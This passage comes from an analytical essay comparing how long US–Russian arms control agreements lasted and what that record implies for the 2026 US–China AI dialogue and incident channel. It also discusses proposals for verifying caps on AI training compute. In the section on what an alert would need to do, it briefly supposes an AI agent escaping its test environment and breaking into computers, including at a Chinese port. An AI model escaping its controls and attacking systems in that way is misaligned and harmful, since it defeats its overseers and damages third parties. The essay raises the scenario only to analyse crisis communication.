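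How long an agreement lasts is also a poor measure of its value. The hotline has lasted 63 years and the INF Treaty lasted about 31, but few people in Western Europe in 1987 would have valued a better hotline more than the removal of the SS-20s. Some benefits outlast the agreement. The 500 tonnes of uranium are gone for good, and neither country has publicly rebuilt the forces it cut under START I. Other benefits end as soon as a country stops participating, as New START's notifications did in 2023.

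A hotline or a launch notice is useful mostly on the rare day when somebody might otherwise misread a radar screen. Its value is hard to prove because nobody can count the wars that didn't happen. But such an agreement takes only a few duty officers to run, so it is worth keeping if it helps even once, as the hotline did in the 1967 war.

### Relations or design

The other objection is that design hardly matters and that agreements last only while Washington and Moscow get along. The Congressional Research Service says that progress in negotiating and carrying out limits depended on the state of the wider relationship.

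Comparing agreements at the same moment helps show whether their differences mattered, because relations were the same for all of them. In early 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off SALT II because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that May the Navy still went to Moscow for its yearly meeting. In 2014 the Pentagon cut most military contacts with Russia after the annexation of Crimea, but New START inspectors kept working. In 2023 Russia suspended New START but kept sending launch notices. Some agreements survived the same bad relations that ended others, so something about the agreements themselves must have made a difference.

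Good relations have not been enough to preserve agreements either. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty while he and Putin were on friendly terms, and the two signed the Moscow Treaty during the withdrawal's notice period. START II failed around the same time.

The state of relations better explains when the two countries sign agreements than how long those agreements last. Ten of the fourteen main agreements date from 1972 to 1979 or from 1987 to 1993, and the two governments have signed no major one since 2010. Relations also shape the design, because negotiators can include inspections only when both governments will accept them. Gorbachev's government let Americans run cables beside a bomb in Kazakhstan, which Brezhnev's probably would not have done. The protocol that followed is still in force under Putin and Trump, though neither would be likely to sign it today.

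## What studies of many agreements say about how long they last

The comparisons so far cover a few agreements between the same two countries. One well-known study of a much larger sample seems to contradict the US–Russian record. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) found that agreements the United States concludes as treaties last longer than its executive agreements.

### Nyarko's count

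The State Department's list *Treaties in Force* includes both treaties and executive agreements. Nyarko recorded when each of the 7,966 agreements reported there from 1982 to 2012 dropped off the list. He then compared how long the two legal forms lasted using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

Survival analysis relies on the hazard rate, the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next period. Suppose an agreement has a 20 percent chance of ending at each change of president. It then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the first change. Its chance of surviving five is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 percent. A modest difference in the hazard rate becomes a large one over time:

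| Changes of president | Chance of survival at 20% risk each time | Chance of survival at 5% risk each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The hotline has survived twelve changes of president. If each change had carried a 20 percent risk of ending it, its chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 7 percent, so the real risk was probably lower. But the hotline attracts attention because it is old, and if two governments sign enough agreements, a few will last a long time by luck.

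The average risk in a group of agreements can also fall over time even if the risk to each one stays the same. If half the agreements have a 20 percent risk of ending at each change of president and half have a 5 percent risk, the average risk is 12.5 percent at the first change. By the fifth, it is about 10 percent among those that remain, because more of the fragile agreements have already ended.

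Nyarko found that treaties still in force were less likely than executive agreements to end in any given year, even after he controlled for subject, partner country, president and how divided the government was. He thinks this is because winning a Senate vote takes political effort, so a president who seeks one shows other governments that he takes the promise seriously.

### Why arms control looks different

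Nyarko's data leave out the withdrawals that make arms control treaties look fragile. He studied only agreements concluded since 1982, which excludes the 1972 ABM Treaty and two of the longest-lived executive agreements, the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. His data end in 2012, before the United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties, so both count as survivors.

The State Department's list also does not show why an agreement ended. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, a reply to Nyarko, points out that an agreement drops off the list whether the United States withdrew, the other side did, or both governments replaced it with a newer one. The Moscow Treaty, which New START replaced in 2011, therefore counts as ended just as it would if a president had repudiated it. An agreement can also stay on the list when it is in trouble, as the INF Treaty did throughout the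 years when Russia was testing the 9M729 missile.

In another reply, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) says that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Many of the executive agreements Nyarko studied are deals to supply surplus American crops to poorer countries. The United States made four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and amounts each time. Their expiry is weak evidence of whether Washington was a reliable partner, since the two governments kept making new ones.

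The remaining problem is selection, because the agreements that become treaties differ from the others before anyone signs them. Nyarko's theory assumes that presidents choose the treaty form to show commitment, but Swaine argues that the Senate often forces the choice. Senators, not the Soviet government, insisted that SALT II be a treaty, and senators also demanded a vote on the Moscow Treaty.

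Most of the apparent clash probably comes from which agreements are made as treaties. Across all subjects, many routine, short-term deals become executive agreements, which makes treaties look durable by comparison. In arms control, the agreements that go to the Senate are mostly limits on weapons, which later presidents are most likely to want to escape. Controlling for subject does not remove this bias, because an agreement to give notice of missile launches and a ceiling on missiles can both be classed as arms limitation. There are also too few arms treaties to have much effect on an average of thousands of agreements.

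So Nyarko's result does not show that a Senate vote would have made the hotline agreement less likely to end, nor does the arms control record show that one shortened the life of the ABM Treaty. Neither body of evidence covers political commitments, such as the promises to keep observing SALT limits. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that such commitments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, so this gap in the evidence is growing.

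### Fixed terms and exit clauses

Koremenos also drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders recorded the problem each agreement had to solve and another recorded its terms, so that knowing one would not influence how they judged the other.

She expected governments to prefer a fixed term when they could not foresee how an agreement's benefits would change, and the sample supported this. She judged 60 percent of the agreements to face high uncertainty of this kind. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements faced such uncertainty far more often than treaties did and were far more likely to have an end date.

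Koremenos's clearest example is the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. A limited term let both groups accept the deal, and governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent, but the cooperation continued. Koremenos therefore thinks researchers should ask how long cooperation lasts rather than how long each document does.

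That is a fair criticism of any table that counts New START's replacement of the Moscow Treaty as a failure. But the countries in the coffee agreements kept negotiating successors because producers wanted high prices and the United States wanted stable governments in Latin America. When New START ran out, the United States did not want a successor on the old terms. A fixed term works well if both sides still want an agreement when it ends, which negotiators cannot know in advance.

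A sample of 234 agreements is also small once researchers divide it by subject and country, and it mainly shows which terms negotiators choose. A term that was sensible at signing can still be the reason an agreement ends. Koremenos suggests that governments may accept agreements without end dates because they require so little. She thinks the coffee agreements changed American policy more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

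Exit clauses, which appear in about 70 percent of the agreements in her sample, involve a similar bargain. The law professor Laurence Helfer has argued that the right to leave makes governments readier to join, but also tempts them to quit when a promise becomes inconvenient. The right to leave can also attract governments that never meant to comply if compliance became burdensome. A notice period reduces the temptation to quit because it gives the other parties time to respond before the exit takes effect. Governments can also use the threat of leaving to demand changes.

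The arms treaties fit parts of this argument. Few Cold War leaders would have signed a ban on missile defenses of unlimited duration without a right to withdraw. But the six months' notice required for withdrawal gave Russia little power to change George W. Bush's mind. An easy exit did not prevent cheating either, since Russia could have left the INF Treaty legally but violated it in secret.

### When checking compliance is dangerous

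Helfer and Koremenos mostly study existing agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why governments make so few of them, even though rivals could save a lot of money by both limiting their weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could remove that fear if they could go anywhere at any time, but that inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned missiles can also see how to attack it.

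They set this out in a mathematical model with two governments, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

1. **Transparency.** Monitoring must be good enough that the government tempted to arm expects to be caught, and so does not try.
2. **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other government would gain more by using the information, in a war or an arms buildup, than by keeping the deal.

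Suppose inspections need at least a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but any with more than a 40 percent chance would expose too many secrets. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, so they make no deal, even though both would be better off with one. If engineers then invent a sensor that allows a 70 percent chance of detection without exposing too many secrets, the governments can agree on any level between 60 and 70 percent.

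In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a government was cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave each side as able to respond as it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of the weapons.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on cases that differ in period and type of weapon:

| Case | Could a rival check without inspectors? | Would inspections expose important secrets? | Result |
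|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, through spies and the press | Not needed | Limits |
| Armies and aircraft, same period | No | Yes | No limits |
| Iraq's weapons programs, 1990s | No | Yes | No stable deal |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Limits |
| INF talks, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No treaty |
| INF talks, 1985–87 | No | Fewer, after a redesign | Treaty |

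Britain opposed inspections between the world wars because they would reveal how weak it was. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on Britain for help against Germany. Iraq had stopped its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

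In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology. The eventual treaty allowed narrower inspections, for which the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a legal one.

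These cases are good evidence that the trade-off has blocked agreements, but weaker evidence that it is the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. They say the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

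The theory is about whether governments make a deal, but the same trade-off can return after they sign one. When Russia refused New START inspections in August 2022, the United States was helping Ukraine fight Russian forces, so information about Russian bases had become more sensitive. Russia gave other reasons and may also have wanted leverage, so the case fits the theory but does not prove it. The dispute over the 9M729 is a closer match. Coe and Vaynman compare their trade-off to the dilemma of a government that catches a cheater but would expose its sources by publishing the proof, a dilemma Washington faced between 2013 and 2017.

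The theory does not explain the end of the ABM Treaty. Satellites could check compliance, but the treaty ended because Bush no longer wanted the limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both governments must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters. Even then, each will hold out for better terms, and the shared benefits may not be enough to stop them. This describes the months before New START expired better than a dispute over inspections does.

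Checking is harder still when a technology also has civilian uses. Officials in the 1920s and 1930s could not agree on limits for military aircraft partly because factories that made airliners could also make bombers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties matter more than whether civilian uses exist: how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and that extra access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Both problems were mild for nuclear-armed missiles, which have no ordinary civilian use.

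### Why hawks ratify more easily

Inspections also matter in the Senate, where most members know much less than the president about whether the other side will comply. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz model this problem. A dovish president, one who would like to cut weapons anyway, might sign a treaty even if he expected the other side to cheat, so senators learn little from his signature. A hawkish president would not take that risk, so his signature is evidence that the deal is safe.

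A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject, usually by promising more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. Other senators can trust the hawk's endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it, because the hawk would have demanded more to support a bad treaty. The extra spending is called the "ratification premium."

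Their list includes fifteen major arms control agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and all nine won approval with no more than six senators opposed. Democratic presidents signed six, and four won approval. The difference in approval rates is not statistically significant, as one would expect with so few cases. Two pairs of agreements provide better evidence.

Richard Nixon got SALT I through Congress easily. For SALT II, Jimmy Carter needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, who wanted larger defense budgets. Carter resisted at first, but on December 12, 1979, he announced an increase of about 4 percent. Kreps and colleagues think he was close to succeeding when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan two weeks later. In the other pair of treaties, the Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, although it had no verification of its own. New START had inspections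 and similar limits, but Barack Obama had to promise about $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had courted, opposed the treaty anyway, though another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed it.

The pairs are not perfectly matched. Russia invaded Georgia between the two votes, and Republicans made large gains in the 2010 elections shortly before the second. The model also cannot distinguish a senator who distrusts a treaty from one who wants to deny the president a victory. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a 2025 article in the journal International Security, also finds that Ronald Reagan's turn to diplomacy is harder to explain than the usual account of hawks making peace suggests.

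Easy ratification did not make agreements last. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and the ABM Treaty by a similar margin, and later Republican presidents left both. A lopsided vote shows that senators trusted the president who signed the treaty, but it does not bind his successor. Obama backed a nuclear modernization program to help get New START through the Senate, but this did not secure lasting Republican support for the treaty, and the program has outlived it.

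### What withdrawal does to later cooperation

A government that leaves a treaty may find it harder to make the next one. Schmidt (2023) argues in *Damaged Relations* that this happens with the treaty's other members rather than with all governments, because governments react to what they have experienced themselves. In a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, the other members of an abandoned treaty later ratified fewer agreements with the country that had left.

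Governments often leave treaties when relations are already deteriorating, and a study of this kind has to account for that. Washington and Moscow made few agreements after the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, but they were also making few before it left, and Russia's violation of the treaty had already done much of the damage. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty goes against the average, since the two governments signed the Moscow Treaty within six months of Bush's notice, though the withdrawal also ended START II's last chance of entering into force.

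Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, adds that when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members often reform it to keep it working, though negotiations with the departing country on other subjects suffer. Most of the US–Russian treaties had only two members, so an exit left nobody to reform them. Even in Open Skies, which had more than thirty members, those who stayed could not replace the American and Russian flights.

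Public opinion seems to recover more easily than relations between governments. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, finds that American withdrawals leave worldwide public support for cooperation largely intact. The withdrawals weaken support mainly among Republicans, who follow the president's lead. She concludes that a later government can return to an agreement its predecessor left. That is true in principle, but public support was not enough to bring the United States back to Open Skies under Joe Biden.

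Governments also leave to bargain. A United Nations University brief (2026) on recent exits from international organizations cites a 2025 book by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, which describes exit in its subtitle as "costly negotiation for institutional change." An organization with many members has reasons to offer concessions to a member that threatens to leave. Russia did not gain such concessions by suspending the conventional forces treaty and the plutonium agreement.

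## What the record implies for US–China agreements on AI

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold AI talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. This is a risk-reduction agreement, like the hotline and the launch notices, and most agreements of that kind between Washington and Moscow have lasted. But the two governments have published only a few sentences about this one, and an earlier AI dialogue ended after one meeting.

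### The dialogue that lapsed

The earlier talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the dialogue as one way to steady relations in general, much like its climate talks with the United States. The Americans saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk.

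The Geneva talks stopped when Donald Trump took office. One person involved in the handover, quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), recalled urging the incoming team to continue them and finding little interest. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, they lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run them, rather than an institution that could test advanced models or had authority over them. The talks had no equivalent of the two navies that looked after the Incidents at Sea Agreement whoever was president.

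In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's new Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals, and that May Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart talks. On September 20, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to renegotiate them.

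### Two announcements

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government published its own list of results. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a next exchange "in November 2026" and a communication channel "for AI incidents." The White House text, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical, except that the forum is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," the channel is for "SI incidents" and the next exchange would come "by" November.

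The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. China's list does not use the new term. For now the two governments probably mean the same thing, since Trump applies "super intelligence" to all AI. The wording could matter later, because many people use the term only for systems far more capable than humans. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the model that caused it was not a super intelligence. Washington and Moscow had similar arguments over what counted as a "heavy" missile and whether a drone was a cruise missile.

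Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the notice each side would give the other was also unclear. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by comparison, was a signed document with an annex on equipment. The parallel announcements are a political commitment, which either government can drop without notice.

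The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the White House published its text, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Both positions leave room for a warning line between the two countries, but neither makes it likely that the line will grow into a set of limits.

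### What November added

Bessent gave more detail in a New York speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

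Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether this was the promised exchange. Yonhap had taken the White House's wording to refer to the leaders' own meeting, while ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a dialogue devoted to AI. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round between officials. The leaders' conversation most likely took its place, though officials may have met quietly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives China's account, reports that Xi urged more coordination on AI safety to keep the technology under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

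Bessent announced the main result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails on AI were good, according to The Korea Times. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. There is no mention of military uses of AI in the Chinese account, so the evidence for the understanding is an American official's description of it.

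Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, Asia Society considered this the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. Bessent's version covers far more, since a nuclear strike is only one kind of major operation, but it calls for only human involvement, which is weaker than control. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a computer's target list is "involved" in the decision, but few people would say he controlled it.

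Neither Trump nor Xi appears to have publicly repeated the Lima wording since Trump returned to office. The three-way declaration in Shenzhen included the older vow against nuclear war but nothing about who, or what, may decide to start one. This does not cancel the 2024 promise, which has no expiry date and requires no action. But a political commitment lasts mainly because leaders keep restating it, and Trump has passed up an obvious chance to do so.

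### Scoring the channel

The US–China AI channel has some, but not all, of the features that separated the lasting US–Russian agreements from the others. The entries in the last column are judgments.

| Feature | AI incident channel, December 2026 | Effect on its chances |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on forces or technology | None | Good |
| Legal form | Two parallel announcements | Poor; easy to drop |
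| Term | None stated | Good; nothing to renew |
| Who runs it | Not announced; the Treasury negotiated it | Poor |
| Checks | None | Poor |
| Exposure to new technology | High | Depends on how broadly the governments define an incident |
| Exposure to third countries | Some, since anyone can run a published model | Slight |
| Visibility in US politics | High | Uncertain |

The lack of a permanent office is the most serious weakness. Asia Society describes a gap in both countries between the people who understand advanced models and the people with the power to act. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing these models, but companies' participation is voluntary. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing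 its evaluations. China has no clearly empowered evaluator either.

Bessent has Trump's confidence, and that helped him reach agreement on the channel. But the Treasury has little background in AI, and his small staff also handles the tariff talks. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and they are due to revisit it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. A breakdown over tariffs or chips could end the AI dialogue too, because the same officials run both.

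The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already does this kind of work with Moscow. Beijing would have to accept a link to it and set up a similar desk. That would be less impressive than a cabinet secretary announcing summit results, but the channel would have staff who stay when the secretary leaves.

The channel's publicity, including reporters' comparisons to the "red telephone," could hurt it. Senator Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the three-way meeting in Shenzhen a betrayal, and Republicans had lost control of Congress earlier that month. A later president might see the channel as part of Trump's friendship with Xi. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone campaigning against a warning line. The Geneva dialogue, which had little publicity, ended through neglect, and the new channel is more likely to end that way than through political opposition.

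### What an alert would have to do

Suppose a software agent run by an American company escapes from its test environment and starts breaking into other computers, including some at a Chinese port. Technicians at the port trace the attack to American servers. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether the US government has attacked them.

For an alert to help, someone at the company has to notice the problem and tell Washington. An American official has to decide it is serious enough to report, with no published threshold to go by. The message then has to reach a Chinese official who is on duty and can pass it upward quickly, and that official's superiors have to believe it.

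A notice that an AI system attacked without orders would be harder to check than a missile launch notice. Russian radar crews can compare a launch notice with the missile's track. Chinese investigators might be able to confirm where an attack came from, but not whether anyone ordered it. An intelligence agency caught breaking into a port's systems could send the same notice.

An AI channel reserved for grave emergencies might go unused for years. Its first message would then lack the long record of accurate notices that makes a missile launch notice credible. The two governments could avoid this by also reporting minor incidents and sending regular test messages, as the hotline's operators did every hour. Frequent reports would also keep the staff in practice and show where the two sides' definitions differ.

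But each report would reveal sensitive information. To explain what happened, Washington might have to disclose how an American model had escaped its controls or which software flaws it had exploited. The sender would have to weigh the harm of revealing this against the risk of being misunderstood.

Cyberattacks are probably the most likely reason for an alert, but the two governments trust each other very little on this subject. Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and of copying American AI models by training on their outputs. Asia Society therefore suggests that technical exchanges could start more easily with nuclear and biological misuse, since neither government wants AI to help other countries or terrorists with either. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since April 2024, so the US has people who know the subject.

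### Calls that Beijing did not take

The two countries' older military channels show why it would be a mistake to judge the AI channel only by whether it stays in force. The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has lasted through five changes of president. Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it provides for regular meetings about encounters at sea and in the air. But it began without detailed rules of conduct, and the two militaries added voluntary ones only in 2014.

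On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. The consultation agreement, then three years old, was little help that day, and American diplomats tried for hours to reach a Chinese official who could tell them about the crew.

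The two defense ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defense ministry later blamed the American decision to use force. China had also canceled the two militaries' maritime consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

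The 1998 agreement has stayed in force, but its meetings have been less reliable and it has been little used in crises. Beijing has reasons for not answering calls in a crisis. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak before the party leadership has decided on a position. Chinese officials have also long suspected that crisis rules make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. The United States has withheld military contacts to show anger too, as it did with Moscow in 1985 and 2014.

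An AI incident might be easier to discuss than a spy plane, because the government sending the alert would often be admitting a fault by its own country's companies rather than defending a military operation. Xi has also publicly asked for coordination on AI safety. But an alert would be most useful during a wider crisis, for example over Taiwan, when each side would be quickest to suspect an attack and Beijing has been least willing to talk. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but they do not appear to have announced its signing.

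A written promise that duty officers will accept messages at any hour, whatever the state of relations, would address part of this problem. The hotline memorandum contains a similar duty to deliver messages, though not to answer them. The promise would work best for short notices that need no reply, because Chinese officers could accept them without waiting for a political decision.

### Could the two countries limit AI training?

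Warnings do not stop companies from building dangerous systems, so some researchers want the United States and China to limit how powerful AI systems may become. Such a limit requires something to count, and most of these researchers choose computing power. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, and the largest data centers use so much land and electricity that satellites can find them.

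Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, drafted one of the strictest proposals for such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at declared, monitored sites.

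An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the kind of arithmetic used for training, so sixteen of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned total. A cheater could hide a cluster that small, but would have to run it for a long time to gain much.

At the declared sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described one method in 2023:

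1. During training, some of the chips save a short digital fingerprint of the model from time to time.
2. Afterwards, the developer gives the inspectors a record of how it trained the model.
3. The inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of the training and see whether the results match the fingerprints.

Inspectors need to check only a sample of a country's declared chips. If a forbidden training run uses 1 percent of them, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that took part. But the sample leaves out any chips the country never declared. This was less of a problem for New START, because a missile needs a silo, submarine or launcher that satellites have a good chance of seeing.

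*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that governments could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI using six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. But nobody has yet built much of this technology or tested it against determined attackers.

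These tools matter because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, monitoring that catches cheaters can also expose secrets. An American company will not show Chinese inspectors its model or training methods. A device that can confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model could make a deal possible, as a sensor did for the INF Treaty. Until such a device exists and both governments trust it, a cap on training would be harder to verify than New START was.

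Limits on deployment raise different problems. If companies must test a model before releasing it, another government can easily see the release and then ask for the test results. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an army doesn't have to release its models at all.

### Where the missile comparison breaks down

In 1987 Ronald Reagan could promise to destroy American missiles because his government owned them, but private companies own the leading American AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for testing how well the most capable models can carry out cyberattacks. The order encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can decline. If a president promised Xi a cap on training, that promise would not automatically bind American companies. The 1961 law on arms cuts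 would probably not apply, since a company's models are not armaments, but the president would probably still need Congress to pass a law giving him power over the companies.

The uranium deal also depended on a private company, USEC, which made money from it. A cap on training would instead cost AI companies money and give them a reason to lobby against it every year. For this reason, Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would work for rules on testing and releasing models.

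Limits on AI would also affect much more of the economy than limits on missiles did. The SS-20 had no civilian use, so destroying it had no effect on ordinary businesses. AI has both properties that Vaynman and Volpe found make limits hard to agree on. Its military and civilian uses look alike, since the same data center can serve a bank and an air force, and the technology is spreading through the whole economy.

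Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy a missile and know it was gone, but if China deleted a banned model, nobody could be sure that no copy remained on a storage drive. Neither government can take back a model that a company has published for anyone to download. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Beijing was courting other countries with such open models, so China would give up influence as well as technology if it agreed to restrict them.

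An AI agreement would also have to keep up with faster technical change than earlier treaties did. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then allow a model as good as GPT-4 after a little more than four years. The ABM Treaty was thirteen years old when the dispute over lasers in space began. An AI treaty might face a similar dispute after one or two years, so it would need a consultative body that could lower the cap without a new vote in either legislature, an arrangement few senators would like.

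The comparison with arms control still holds in some ways. Like missiles, chips are physical objects, and only a handful of factories make the best ones. Existing models can be copied, but a limit on future training avoids that problem, much as a test ban can stop a weapon before any army has it. The SALT negotiators missed the chance to do this with multiple-warhead missiles.

### Whether to start small

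Many specialists on both sides favor modest steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any big problem and might at most settle basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

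The arms control record supports starting with a warning line, since the missile launch notices required little of either country and outlasted New START. A warning line also gives officials practice in dealing with each other, which they would need to run a larger agreement.

The objection is that leaders may treat the small step as sufficient. In September, Trump agreed to the channel but publicly rejected new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He can now point to the channel when asked what he is doing about dangerous AI. Warnings also come too late for some dangers. Once someone has published a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon, telling Beijing does not make it less available. People who expect such models within a few years have good reason to worry about spending those years on the wording of an incident report.

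The Cold War offers little evidence that small agreements crowded out large ones. The hotline, the naval agreement and the risk reduction centers each came within months of a treaty limiting weapons or tests. This timing does not show that small agreements lead to large ones, because in each case both governments already wanted to limit weapons. Washington and Beijing have not shown that they want to limit AI, so the channel is probably not displacing a larger agreement that was about to happen. A serious accident could make them want limits, and they would then need ways to check each other's compliance that do not yet exist.

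The United States and China could start testing those methods now without agreeing to any limit. American and Soviet scientists did this with their cables in 1988, before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect. Each government could invite the other's engineers to attach monitoring devices to a small data center running older chips and ordinary software. Each side's engineers would then try to hide a training run from the other's devices. Bessent's plan to share methods for testing models would not achieve this, because it covers how each country examines its own AI, not how it could check the other's. Security officials in both countries would object to the visits, as American and Soviet officials did in the 1980s, but their objections would be easiest to overcome at a site with nothing secret in it.
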